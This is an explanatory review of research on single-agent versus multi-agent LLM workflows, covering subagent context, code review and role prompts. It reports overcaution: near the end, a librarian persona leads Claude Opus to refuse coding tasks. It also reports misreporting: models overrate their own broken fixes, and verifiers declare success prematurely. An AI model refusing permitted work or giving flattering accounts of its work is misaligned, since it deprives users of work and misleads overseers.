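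Merging the calls cut AFlow's total cost for the six benchmarks from $6.28 to $4.09, and OneFlow's from $2.14 to $1.71. Xu and colleagues calculated these savings rather than measuring them. They counted each message in the final conversation once, as if cached text were free, but providers charge a reduced price for it. In these totals, the size of the workflow also matters more than merging does. Replacing AFlow's workflows with OneFlow's, without merging any calls, saved about two thirds of the cost, while merging AFlow's calls saved about one third.

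The researchers measured speed with Qwen3-8B, which they ran themselves. When AFlow ran in one conversation instead of several agents, its HumanEval score rose from 86.8% to 90.5%, or about five more of the 131 problems. Its average time per problem barely changed, from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds. OneFlow's score rose from 87.0% to 87.4%, but its time per problem also rose, from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds, and the number of problems it solved per second fell from 2.47 to 1.70. So in the one case with real measurements, cache reuse roughly made up for the longer context and saved little or no time.

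The Qwen results also show that the experiment is far from the case the proposition describes. AFlow's separate calls used 2,302 input tokens per problem, while the single conversation used 3,269 because it accumulated history that the separate calls left out. Each role therefore had different context in the two versions, and its instructions appeared in a different position. With Qwen, AFlow's score fell by 3.7 points on HotpotQA and rose by 3.7 points on HumanEval, so these differences can lower or raise the score.

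Xu and colleagues report that on TravelPlanner, where the model uses tools to plan trips, one conversation matched the success rate of the original workflows at a lower cost.

### Two models in one workflow

If two agents run on different models, the proof's central step fails, because the same text no longer gives the same probabilities. The models also can't share a KV cache. Xu and colleagues tried one such case, using AFlow to design workflows that used both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

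The mixed workflows scored 87.0% on HumanEval, 80.0% on MBPP, 93.6% on GSM8K, 55.7% on MATH, 75.1% on HotpotQA and 85.5% on DROP. OneFlow, run in one conversation with only GPT-4o mini, averaged about the same. It did better on the two code benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and worse on the other four. The mixed workflows never clearly beat the best workflow that used a single model.

This is weak evidence against mixing models because it covers only one pair of models and one search method. The search also had instructions to give both models meaningful roles, which made it less likely to find a single-model workflow even if one would have been better. Xu and colleagues call it a pilot and expect that well-designed mixed workflows can be very useful, for instance by sending easy tasks to a small model.

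All the models that ran these workflows are old by the standards of late 2026, and the tasks are short. With GPT-4o mini, AFlow's separate calls used a total of about 2,000 to 11,000 input tokens per problem, while the five subagents that documented Willison's templates used about 420,000 tokens.

### Skills instead of agents

Li goes further than Xu and colleagues by putting the whole workflow into one call. Each agent becomes a skill, which Li defines as a short description used to select it, instructions for carrying it out and, if needed, an external tool. For school maths problems, a decomposer, a solver and a verifier became three labelled sections of a single answer.

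With GPT-4o mini, accuracy went from 94% to 92% on GSM8K and from 84% to 88% on HotpotQA. On the third benchmark, HumanEval, both versions scored 100%, but Li checked only whether the code was syntactically valid, not whether it worked. Across the three benchmarks, the single call used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long. The single call differs from the single agent in Proposition 1 because the model's context includes the verifier's instructions while it is still solving the problem.

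A single agent with many skills has to pick the right skill. Li tested this with made-up libraries of 5 to 200 skills. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Similar descriptions caused much of the drop. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly different skills, but adding a similar skill for each one, such as an average alongside a sum, lowered accuracy by 7 to 30%. Sorting the skills into categories and choosing in two stages helped.

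Li presents this as a limit on replacing agents with skills, but using separate agents doesn't remove it. A main agent in Claude Code also chooses among subagents based on their descriptions, and would presumably make more mistakes if it had 200 similar descriptions to choose from.

### When the conversation gets long

There is a theoretical reason to expect that one agent with the whole context should never lose. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, consider agents that pass messages instead of sharing a history. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context and M a message written from C. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that

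I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing tells us about another. In other words, a message can't contain more information about the answer than the context it came from. Anyone who has C could write M and then do whatever the reader of M would do.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require combining several facts, with models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families. They gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same budget of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0%, agents working in sequence 37.6% and debating agents 38.0%. With 100 tokens, single agents did worse than agents working in sequence, averaging 29.0% against 36.4%, but Tran and Kiela say this budget is too small for useful reasoning.

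The inequality concerns the best possible reader of C, and actual models get worse at using a context as it grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare that loss with the information lost when one agent hands over to the next. In the simplest version of their model, errors rise in proportion to context length and a new agent takes over at every step. Fresh agents then win once the number of steps exceeds

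2(h + λs) / (λk)

where h is the loss at each handoff, λ the added error per token of context, s the length of the handoff note and k the number of tokens each step adds. In their illustration each handoff ruins about 2% of runs (h = 0.02), λ is 0.000005, notes are 300 tokens long and steps add 400. The formula gives 21.5, so fresh agents win from the 22nd step on.

They then ran a real test with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to keep a running balance through a list of transactions, some of which referred to earlier ones. One version used a single growing conversation. The other started a fresh context after every five transactions, with a short note from the previous agent. Neither version relied on specialist roles. The table shows how often each got the final balance right, over 100 lists of each length.

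| Transactions | One conversation | Fresh context every five |
| -: | -: | -: |
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

In the single conversation, the error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% when the context was under 2,000 tokens to 71% when it was over 36,000. For lists of 100 transactions, it used 2.0 million input tokens per list, compared with 0.2 million for the fresh contexts. Most of the 2.0 million were repeats. With perfect cache reuse, the single conversation would have had to process only about 40,000 new tokens, plus its own answers, but every final balance would still have been wrong.

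Tian and colleagues gave a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, several tasks at once in a single conversation, and it sometimes applied instructions for one task to another. For example, if a user said during a lookup not to modify the code, the model could stop a code change that was already under way. The single conversation succeeded in 4 of 12 such tests, while their system of separate contexts succeeded in 11. On tasks that involved only coding, the two did equally well. Over all 150 tests, a team of agents that exchanged messages did worse than the single conversation, 60.0% against 66.0%, so separate contexts don't always help.

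*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports the largest effect of dividing a long tool-use task among agents. Replacing the several agents in its Android phone-operating system with one, while keeping nearly everything else the same, lowered the success rate from 79.4% to 53.3%.

Two other replies compare multi-agent workflows with a single agent that works in its own way, which tests whether the workflow is worth having. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran six workflows on GPT-4.1 over ten benchmarks. Five scored 1.7 to 8.8 points below the single agent, and one scored 3.1 points above it while using 1.27 times as many tokens. On the longer GAIA tasks, a different workflow scored 46.7% against the single agent's 37.6% and used fewer tokens, though in only one run.

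Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six automatic methods, including AFlow. These rarely beat asking one model five times and taking the most common answer, and they cost up to ten times as much. Matching an AFlow workflow, as Xu and colleagues' single agent mostly did, is therefore a fairly undemanding standard. A workflow designed by experts did much better on a task with long tables of share prices. It gave each investor's transactions to separate agents and left the final comparison to ordinary code. As Anchan and Sen point out, this raised GPT-5's score from 57.0% to 96.5% but GPT-4o's only from 22.1% to 22.6%. GPT-4o mini, which Xu and colleagues used for every role in their main tests, may likewise have been too weak to gain much from separate contexts.

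## What changes when a subagent cannot see the conversation

A fresh subagent doesn't see the earlier conversation, so it may miss a detail it needs. But that conversation may also be mostly old search results and abandoned plans that would only get in the way. We can't use Xu and colleagues' proof to determine which effect is larger, because it assumes that every agent reads the same history.

### Changing only the context

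Ruan and colleagues tested this in AOrchestra, whose main agent writes each subagent's role at run time. They ran 50 GAIA questions under three settings, changing only the subagent's context and keeping its model, tools and system prompt the same. In the first setting, the subagent received only its task instruction. In the second, it inherited the main agent's whole context. In the third, which is how AOrchestra normally works, the main agent picked out the relevant history and compressed it for the subagent.

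Ruan and colleagues report the percentage of correct answers at each of GAIA's three difficulty levels. These percentages are possible only if the levels contain 19, 27 and 4 questions, which gives the following numbers of correct answers.

| History passed on | Level 1 (of 19) | Level 2 (of 27) | Level 3 (of 4) | Total (of 50) | Printed average |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| None | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 (84%) | 86% |
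| All of it | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 (84%) | 84% |
| A selection | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 (92%) | 96% |

Subagents did best when given a selection of the history, and did no better with the full history than with none. This holds for both the printed averages and the level scores, although two of the averages are higher than the level scores allow. Ruan and colleagues explain that subagents without history lacked clues from earlier steps, while the full history often added irrelevant material.

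The sample is too small to confirm this. By the level scores, the selection is four questions ahead. Even in the most favourable case, where it gained those four and lost none, four differences would all favour the same setting one time in eight (2 × ½⁴) if the settings were equally good. By the printed averages, the selection is five questions ahead of no history and six ahead of full history, and the same calculation gives one in 16 and one in 32. The tie between no history and full history is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from two opposite effects cancelling out or from no effect. The selection also depends on a main agent that can tell what is relevant.

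### Cognition and Anthropic in June 2025

Two companies published seemingly opposite advice on this within a day of each other. One was Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In its blog post *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argued that agents working in parallel make fragile systems because each lacks context that the others have.

In Yan's example, a main agent has to build a clone of the game Flappy Bird, and it gives the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves the wrong way. Yan argues that copying the user's original request to both wouldn't be enough, because a real conversation has many turns and tool results, any of which may affect how to interpret the subtask. Yan's first rule is therefore to share full agent traces, not just individual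 messages.

Even with a shared history, the bird and the background may come out in different visual styles, because neither subagent can see what the other is doing. The second rule is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. A fork would fix the first problem, because it has the whole conversation up to the split, but not the second, because it can't see what the other fork does afterwards. Yan recommended a single agent that does everything in sequence, with another model to compress the history when a task gets very long. Yan uses the Flappy Bird case as an illustration and reports no measurements.

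The next day, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* argued for subagents that search in parallel. One test was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, while the multi-agent system split up the question and found the answers. Anthropic adds that separate searches depend less on whichever lead turned up first.

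Anthropic had also run into the losses Yan described. When the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent specify an objective, an output format, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of the task. This helps only to the extent that the lead agent knows in advance what the subagent will need.

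The two posts disagree less than their titles suggest, because Yan was mainly thinking of agents that write code, while Anthropic was mainly thinking of agents that read. Two subagents can read the same web page without conflict, but two that edit the same program may make incompatible choices. Yan noted that Claude Code's subagents at the time usually answered questions and didn't write code, and Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research tasks do.

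Anthropic's own data suggest that its 90.2% gain came largely from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find online facts, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic also cut research time by up to 90%, but only compared with its earlier agents, which searched sequentially. Part of that speedup came from letting each subagent call several tools at once, which a single agent could also do.

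### Less text to read

Anthropic's later guide *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent that has to find out why a product doesn't work. If the agent looks up the order itself, it adds more than 2,000 tokens of purchases and shipping details to its context, nearly all irrelevant to the fault. A subagent can do the lookup instead and return only the 50 to 100 tokens the main agent needs. Anthropic recommends using a subagent when a subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens and most of them don't matter to the main task.

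The main agent gets most of the benefit, since it has less to process in every later call. If it needs a shipping date that the report left out, it has to ask again. A harness can also shorten the conversation without subagents by replacing old parts with a summary, and Anthropic says better tools for this are reducing the need for separate agents.

Anchan and Sen's test with running balances showed how badly a small model can do as its context grows. Engineers call this loss "context rot", the title of a 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber at Chroma. According to Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the report found that performance declined in 18 models, often unevenly. Song also cites work from 2024 in which models used the middle of a long context less than its beginning and end. A subagent that starts with 5,000 tokens instead of 50,000 avoids much of this decline, at least until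 it fills its own window.

Microsoft researchers found a related decline when they gave agents more work. Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *CORPGEN*, tested agents that operate office programs by clicking and typing. They increased the number of tasks in one continuous run from 12 to 46, with many tasks under way at once. The share that each agent completed fell by nearly half:

| Agent | 12 tasks | 46 tasks |
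| :- | -: | -: |
| UFO2 | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 16.7% | 8.7% |
| Hierarchical agent | 25.0% | 14.1% |

These percentages look worse than the underlying counts. OpenAI's model completed two of 12 tasks and four of 46, so it finished more tasks under the heavier load. Jaye and colleagues attribute the lower completion rate to the fuller context, the mixing up of tasks, the dependencies between tasks and the constant need to choose what to do next. The experiment changed all four together. Their system, CorpGen, gives research and computer operation to subagents with separate contexts, and it raised completion from 4.3% to as much as 15.2%. But CorpGen also added planning, memory and summaries, and the largest gain came from reusing records of earlier successful runs, not from the separate contexts.

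### A reviewer that hasn't read the author's reasoning

The code reviewer in the login example can read the code but not the conversation that led to it. Cognition now reviews code this way. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports that Devin's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits, about 58% of them severe, and that the review works best when the coding agent and the reviewer share no context beforehand. The reviewer has to work backwards from the code, so it may question an insecure design that the user asked for and the coding agent accepted. It also has much less to read than an agent that has been working for hours. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the context, so we can't tell how much the separation helps.

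*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the MATS research programme, compares how well models rate their own code in the same conversation and in a new one. Models wrote fixes for real software issues and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each was to be correct. Tests showed which fixes worked. The researchers measured the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. It was 0.99 when the model rated its code in a new context, 0.92 when it rated the code in the next turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one answer. The models mainly overrated their broken fixes.

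Khullar and colleagues found that a model rated code more generously when the code was in its own earlier turn than when it was in a message from the user. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. This suggests that a fork would be a worse reviewer than a fresh subagent, because a fork inherits the main agent's turns, although the study didn't test forks. A person could get the same benefit as using a fresh subagent by pasting the code into a new chat, without a role prompt or a name.

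Song tested a harder job, finding particular errors rather than rating a whole fix. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean (ten pieces of Python code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts), and five errors were planted in each. The same model reviewed them in four ways. In the table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines the two.

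| Review | What the reviewer could read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| :- | :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Same session | the whole history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | the history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| New session with request | the original request and the text | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| New session | the text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

A review in a new session with only the text clearly beat a second review in the old session (p = 0.004), but it didn't clearly beat a single review there (p = 0.26). The new-session review and the single review found the same average number of planted errors, 1.4 out of five per text, but the new-session review reported fewer other problems, 3.1 against 4.2. Some of those other problems may have been real faults.

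In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that a new session with only the text beat all three alternatives. Song withdrew most of that claim in the updated version. The earlier tests used only the first of three runs, and this kind of review came first only in that run. Song also excluded one run of same-session reviews because its records may not have been unedited model output. With that run included, all three advantages would be statistically significant. The program that matched findings to planted errors may have favoured the old session, because it searched for Korean keywords and many of the new session's reviews were in English.

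We therefore have good evidence that a model judges its own code more accurately in a new context, but not that it finds more errors there. A new context alone also doesn't guarantee a better review. The session that also had the original request did no better than the old session, and it is the one most like an ordinary subagent with a delegation message.

### How much a second opinion from the same model adds

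A reviewer that hasn't read the author's reasoning still has the same training. If both runs of the model share a misconception about password security, an empty context won't remove it.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much copies of one model share their errors. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Each answer's error has two parts:

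error = the model's average error on that question + the deviation of this answer

Averaging many answers from one model cancels only the second part. The first is the same in every copy, so it stays. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, against 0.591 for answers from different models. A standard formula turns a correlation ρ into the number of independent answers that N correlated answers are worth:

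N(effective) = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Two answers from the same model are then worth about 1.05 independent ones, and thirty are worth 1.10. Two answers from different models are worth about 1.26. A team of thirty copies reduced a single copy's error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had also been free of shared error on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%.

The copies didn't influence one another. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the average error on each question, the remaining errors were essentially uncorrelated. When they had the agents debate for three rounds, the spread of answers within a team shrank by 93%, but the shared error stayed the same. Agreement between several copies is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

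These numbers don't transfer directly to code review. The models were small, with at most 72 billion parameters, their reasoning modes were off, and every copy answered the same question from the same prompt. A reviewer has a different task from the author, and it may spot a mistake that it would also have made when writing the code.

Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), is closer to review and uses the same 150 planted errors. In the first run, one review by Opus in a new session found 56 of them. Adding a second Opus review, also in a new session, raised the total to 64, while adding a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer here, because two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 errors to the mixed pair's 82 among the 145 where both pairs could be compared. The first run was also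 among the most favourable to the mixed pair.

Song also compared which errors the reviews found, as the share of all errors found by either review that both had found:

| Pair of reviews | Average overlap |
| :- | -: |
| Opus, both in the old session | 61.8% |
| Opus, one in the old session and one in a new one | 59.9% |
| Opus, each in its own new session | 52.2% |
| Opus in a new session and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |
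| Opus in a new session and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% |

The second row is the most relevant to subagents. Moving the review to a new context had no visible effect on which errors Opus found, but overlap was lower when a different model did the review. Overlap also depends on how many errors each reviewer finds, so the Gemini model's figure is low partly because it is a weaker model.

Repeated calls add little with newer models too. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested majority votes on questions about legal documents. A single call to Gemini-3.5-Flash was right 83.33% of the time, and so was the majority of three identical calls.

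Different models' errors aren't independent either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language-model judges was equivalent to about 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture.

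A second context can therefore catch a random slip, or a mistake caused by the first conversation. It is much less likely to catch one that the model makes in any context. When that kind of mistake would be serious, a test, a different model or a person is a better check than another subagent on the same model.

### How the advice changed

By April 2026 Cognition was using several agents itself. Yan still advised against agents that write in parallel, but recommended setups in which one agent writes and others search, advise or review. Devin can also split a large project among child agents. This took more work than Cognition expected, partly because parent agents wrongly assumed that their children could see certain information. Parent agents also tended to give overly detailed orders about code they didn't know well. So a delegation message can do harm by including too much as well as too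 little.

Anthropic was more cautious about multi-agent systems in its later guide. It wrote that they use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks and often take longer overall. Anthropic has seen teams spend months building elaborate systems, then find that a better prompt for a single agent worked just as well. It compares the loss of information at each handoff to the game of telephone. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

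The guide recommends dividing work by the context it needs rather than by job title. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because the feature's purpose is already in its context. When a task needs long familiarity with one part of a project, an agent can keep running between assignments. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* suggests these "teammates" for jobs like moving a large code base to a new framework, one service at a time.

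Cognition and Anthropic now agree on most of this, but not on code review. Anthropic lists using a separate code reviewer among the ways of dividing work that lose context. It recommends a separate verifier only where the verifier can run tests against clear criteria, and warns that even then it may declare success after one or two tests. Yan thinks it helps that the reviewer can't see the conversation, provided that the coding agent then uses its knowledge of the conversation to filter the reviewer's findings. Song's experiments are too uncertain to settle this.

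### A comparison with equal budgets

Anthropic's research system used far more tokens than the agent it beat. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) removed much of that token advantage in comparing a single agent with four kinds of multi-agent system, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All the systems used the same prompts and tools. They also had the same limit on total steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than the single agent.

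In the "centralised" kind, a main agent hands out subtasks and collects the results. In the "independent" kind, the agents work alone and the harness joins their answers. In the "decentralised" kind, the agents debate one another. The "hybrid" kind has a main agent, but the other agents also send some messages directly to each other. For five of the six benchmarks, the table shows how the worst and best scores among the four kinds differ from the single agent's score.

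| Benchmark | Worst | Best |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | −35% | +9.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | −11% | +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | −70.0% | −39.1% |

On Terminal-Bench, the sixth benchmark, independent agents gained 2% and the centralised system lost 19%. The Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench results come from only 20 tasks per configuration.

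The finance tasks divide naturally because subagents can study regulatory filings and news separately. The centralised system raised the average score there from 34.9% to 63.1%. In PlanCraft, a single agent can make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. The centralised system assigned the recipe to one subagent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third subagent did necessary work.

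Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already scored above about 45%. The type of task might explain this instead, and six benchmarks are too few to tell. The single agent scored 56.8% on PlanCraft, which is strictly sequential, and 34.9% on the finance tasks, which are easy to divide. On held-out data, the researchers' statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement of agents in 87% of cases.

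Unlike Anthropic, Kim and colleagues tested whether one agent or several would do better on the same fixed budget. A Claude Code user, however, can start a subagent without giving the main agent fewer steps. Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents, their messages and the division of work at the same time, so their results can't show how much of a gain or loss comes from the missing history.

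In some workplaces, the choice hardly matters. *Building an internal agent* describes an agent that Will Larson built for a company's internal workflows. Larson often thought the agent needed subagents but kept finding an alternative that felt more natural. He eventually added them and let the main agent choose which files each one could read, but found that they weren't "particularly important to our current workflows". They became extremely useful, according to a later addendum, once ordinary code ran the workflow and called a model for one specific decision, which left no main conversation for the subagent to see.

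## What a role prompt changes in the output

A fresh subagent starts without the earlier conversation but with a role prompt, which often opens with a persona such as "You are a senior code reviewer". In experiments, expert personas have changed the style of answers more reliably than their correctness, although many people add them in the hope of getting better work.

### The four parts of the reviewer's prompt

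The role prompt for Anthropic's code reviewer is under a hundred words long. Each of its four parts can affect the review differently.

| Part | In the code reviewer | What it can change |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Persona | a senior reviewer with high standards of quality and security | tone, length, how strict the model is |
| Procedure | run `git diff`, focus on the modified files, begin at once | which text the model reads |
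| Checklist | eight points, from readable code to performance | which problems the model looks for |
| Output format | critical issues, warnings and suggestions, with examples of fixes | what the model has to write, and sometimes its verdict |

The procedure has the most direct effect, because the rest of the review depends on what the model has read. By default, `git diff` leaves out new files that Git isn't tracking yet. If the login page is one of them, the reviewer has to notice its name in the Git snapshot and open it separately.

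The wording of a checklist can matter too. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) tests prompts that warn a model about its usual errors on tasks such as logic problems. Replacing the written guidance with a bare list of error types lowered accuracy, and shortening the guidance lowered it by about two percentage points. Anthropic's checklist is a bare list with entries such as "Proper error handling", so a sentence on what counts as proper might improve it.

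Larger models depend less on worked examples and format specifications in the prompt. In *PRIME* (2026), removing the worked examples lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on algorithmic problems from 83.8% to 72.1%, but a 120-billion-parameter model's only from 96.4% to 94.1%. Removing the format specification lowered their scores by 4.6 and 0.7 points, respectively. Some instructions have almost no effect, as in a test cited by *mimeo* (2026) of 49 public skills on about 565 software tasks.

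The output format can affect the verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a correct and a buggy solution to each of more than 700 programming tasks. In one version the models only had to answer yes or no to whether the code met the requirement, in another they also had to explain their answer, and in a third they had to explain it and fix any code they rejected. The more the models had to write, the more often they misjudged the code, mainly by rejecting correct solutions. Anthropic's reviewer prompt also includes a request for examples of fixes, which may lead to more false alarms.

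### Why a test of the whole prompt can't credit the persona

Suppose a team compares Anthropic's reviewer, whose prompt includes both a persona and a checklist, with a plain request to review the code, and the reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted bugs instead of 8. The persona may account for all four extra bugs or none of them. It may even have made the reviewer miss a bug, with the checklist making up for the loss.

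Deleting only the persona is a better test, but its result may depend on the other parts. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes seven-part prompts for a very small model (0.8 billion parameters), with parts including a role, a duty and a voice. Removing any one part lowered accuracy. When the parts were added one at a time, two of them lowered the score, yet the complete prompt did best. A full test of the reviewer's four parts would need all 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

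When a model does better after its role prompt changes, the new role may not be the cause. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems as an "expert competitive programmer" and then check its solutions as an "expert code reviewer". Its pass rate rose from 71.6% to 84.5%. But in the second call, the model also had a finished draft, instructions to look for bugs and missing edge cases, and more time to reason. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed its own drafts with the same prompt, its pass rate stayed at 91.4% because it fixed three programs and broke three.

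*Engagement in Code Review* (2025) avoids this problem by testing a role and an instruction separately before combining them. The combination gave the best ChatGPT-4o reviews, but they were judged on format, actionability, fitness for purpose and tone, so this isn't evidence that the role helped find bugs.

### Questions with a right answer

Researchers can isolate a persona's effect more easily on exam questions, where the rest of the prompt is short. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested twelve personas, each at three lengths, on six open-weight models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest versions and 66.3% with the longest.

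Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes a model concentrate on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts, though this explanation is only a guess. In one of their examples, a small Mistral model was asked for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but miscounted the outcomes when given the persona of a mathematics expert.

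Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) got better results with expert personas in *Principled Personas*. They tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks, using personas such as "You are an expert in biology". Depending on the model and the type of expert, accuracy rose or showed no significant change on 78 to 100% of the tasks. Personas that another model had tailored to each question did best, especially narrow ones such as an expert in Minoan civilization.

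The same models were surprisingly sensitive to details irrelevant to the task, such as being told that their name was Alexander or that their favourite colour was red. Details like these lowered accuracy by up to almost 30 percentage points. That figure is a worst case, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored the twelve names by whichever did worst on a task, and the worst of twelve will often look bad by chance. But names and colours also lowered accuracy significantly on average. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details helped only the largest ones, with at least 70 billion parameters.

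*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) has the cleanest comparison on a recent model. Kassis works for K-Dense, a company that publishes long role prompts, called profiles here, for 503 scientific and engineering professions. A typical profile opens with a one-sentence role and has about 2,500 words on workflows, tools and common mistakes. Kassis gave Gemini 3.8 Flash 4,488 science questions under five system prompts and reported how the full profile compared with each of the others. The average differences below are measured against the plain prompt instead.

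| System prompt | Accuracy compared with the plain prompt |
| :- | -: |
| "You are a helpful assistant" (the plain prompt) | 0 |
| The matching profession's opening sentence only | −0.1 points |
| A general guide to scientific rigour | +0.3 points |
| A full profile of an unrelated profession | −0.3 points |
| The full profile of the matching profession | −0.6 points |

The uncertainty range for the full profile is −1.5 to +0.2 points, so none of these prompts clearly helped or hurt. The unrelated profession did about as well as the right one, so the model probably gained no expertise from the profile. Kassis had a commercial reason to hope for the opposite result, which makes this one more credible.

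Other tests of accuracy mostly agree. Kassis cites a 2025 Wharton School report by Basil and colleagues that found no consistent benefit from expert personas across six models on two sets of difficult questions. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 52.6% without a personality and between 52.0% and 53.5% when it was told to be more or less agreeable or extraverted.

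### Answers that a judge rates

Personas look better when a judge rates the whole answer. Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, in which a language model scores open-ended answers from 1 to 10. Expert personas raised the average score by 0.65 in Extraction (pulling information out of a text), by 0.60 in STEM and by 0.40 in Reasoning. They lowered it by 0.65 in Coding, 0.20 in Humanities and 0.10 in Math.

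These category scores are sensitive to individual questions because MT-Bench has only ten per category. In the dice example, the persona lowered the answer's score from 9 to 1.5, and a drop that large could lower a category's average by up to 0.75 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains in STEM to a more structured format, which the judge rated higher, rather than to new facts.

A persona can also strengthen behaviour that the model learned in training. On one benchmark, a long "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. This was about twice the gain from a short version of the persona.

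In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) split the judge's rating into separate qualities. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions covering 38 expert roles, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them. The table compares no role, a generic line such as "You are an expert economist", and a fuller role prompt that a program picked to suit the question.

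| Prompt | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Accuracy | Average of six qualities |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.39 |
| Generic expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.37 |
| Selected role | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.38 |

The averages are nearly identical because the gain in depth and the loss in clarity cancel out. Selected roles scored slightly higher on requests for advice, such as whether chest pain is worrying (4.40 against 4.38), and lower on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44). Role prompts made the answers longer and more technical, so the judge may have scored jargon as depth.

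### Writing code and using tools

In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) tested personas on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model did each of twelve programming tasks five times without a persona and five times with each of three personas. The personas were short biographies with no instructions about how to code. Maya was a senior engineer who likes structure, Ron a start-up engineer who likes brevity, and Linnea a research librarian. The table shows the average share of tests that the code passed.

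| Persona | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| :- | -: | -: |
| None | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Maya, thorough engineer | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Ron, brief engineer | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Linnea, librarian | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Given the librarian prompt, Opus wrote in 55 of 60 answers that it was a librarian and not a programmer, or something similar. Twelve of the 60 answers contained no code. Those twelve account for most of the drop, since the other 48 must have averaged about 0.84. GPT-5.5 never described itself this way and simply wrote the code.

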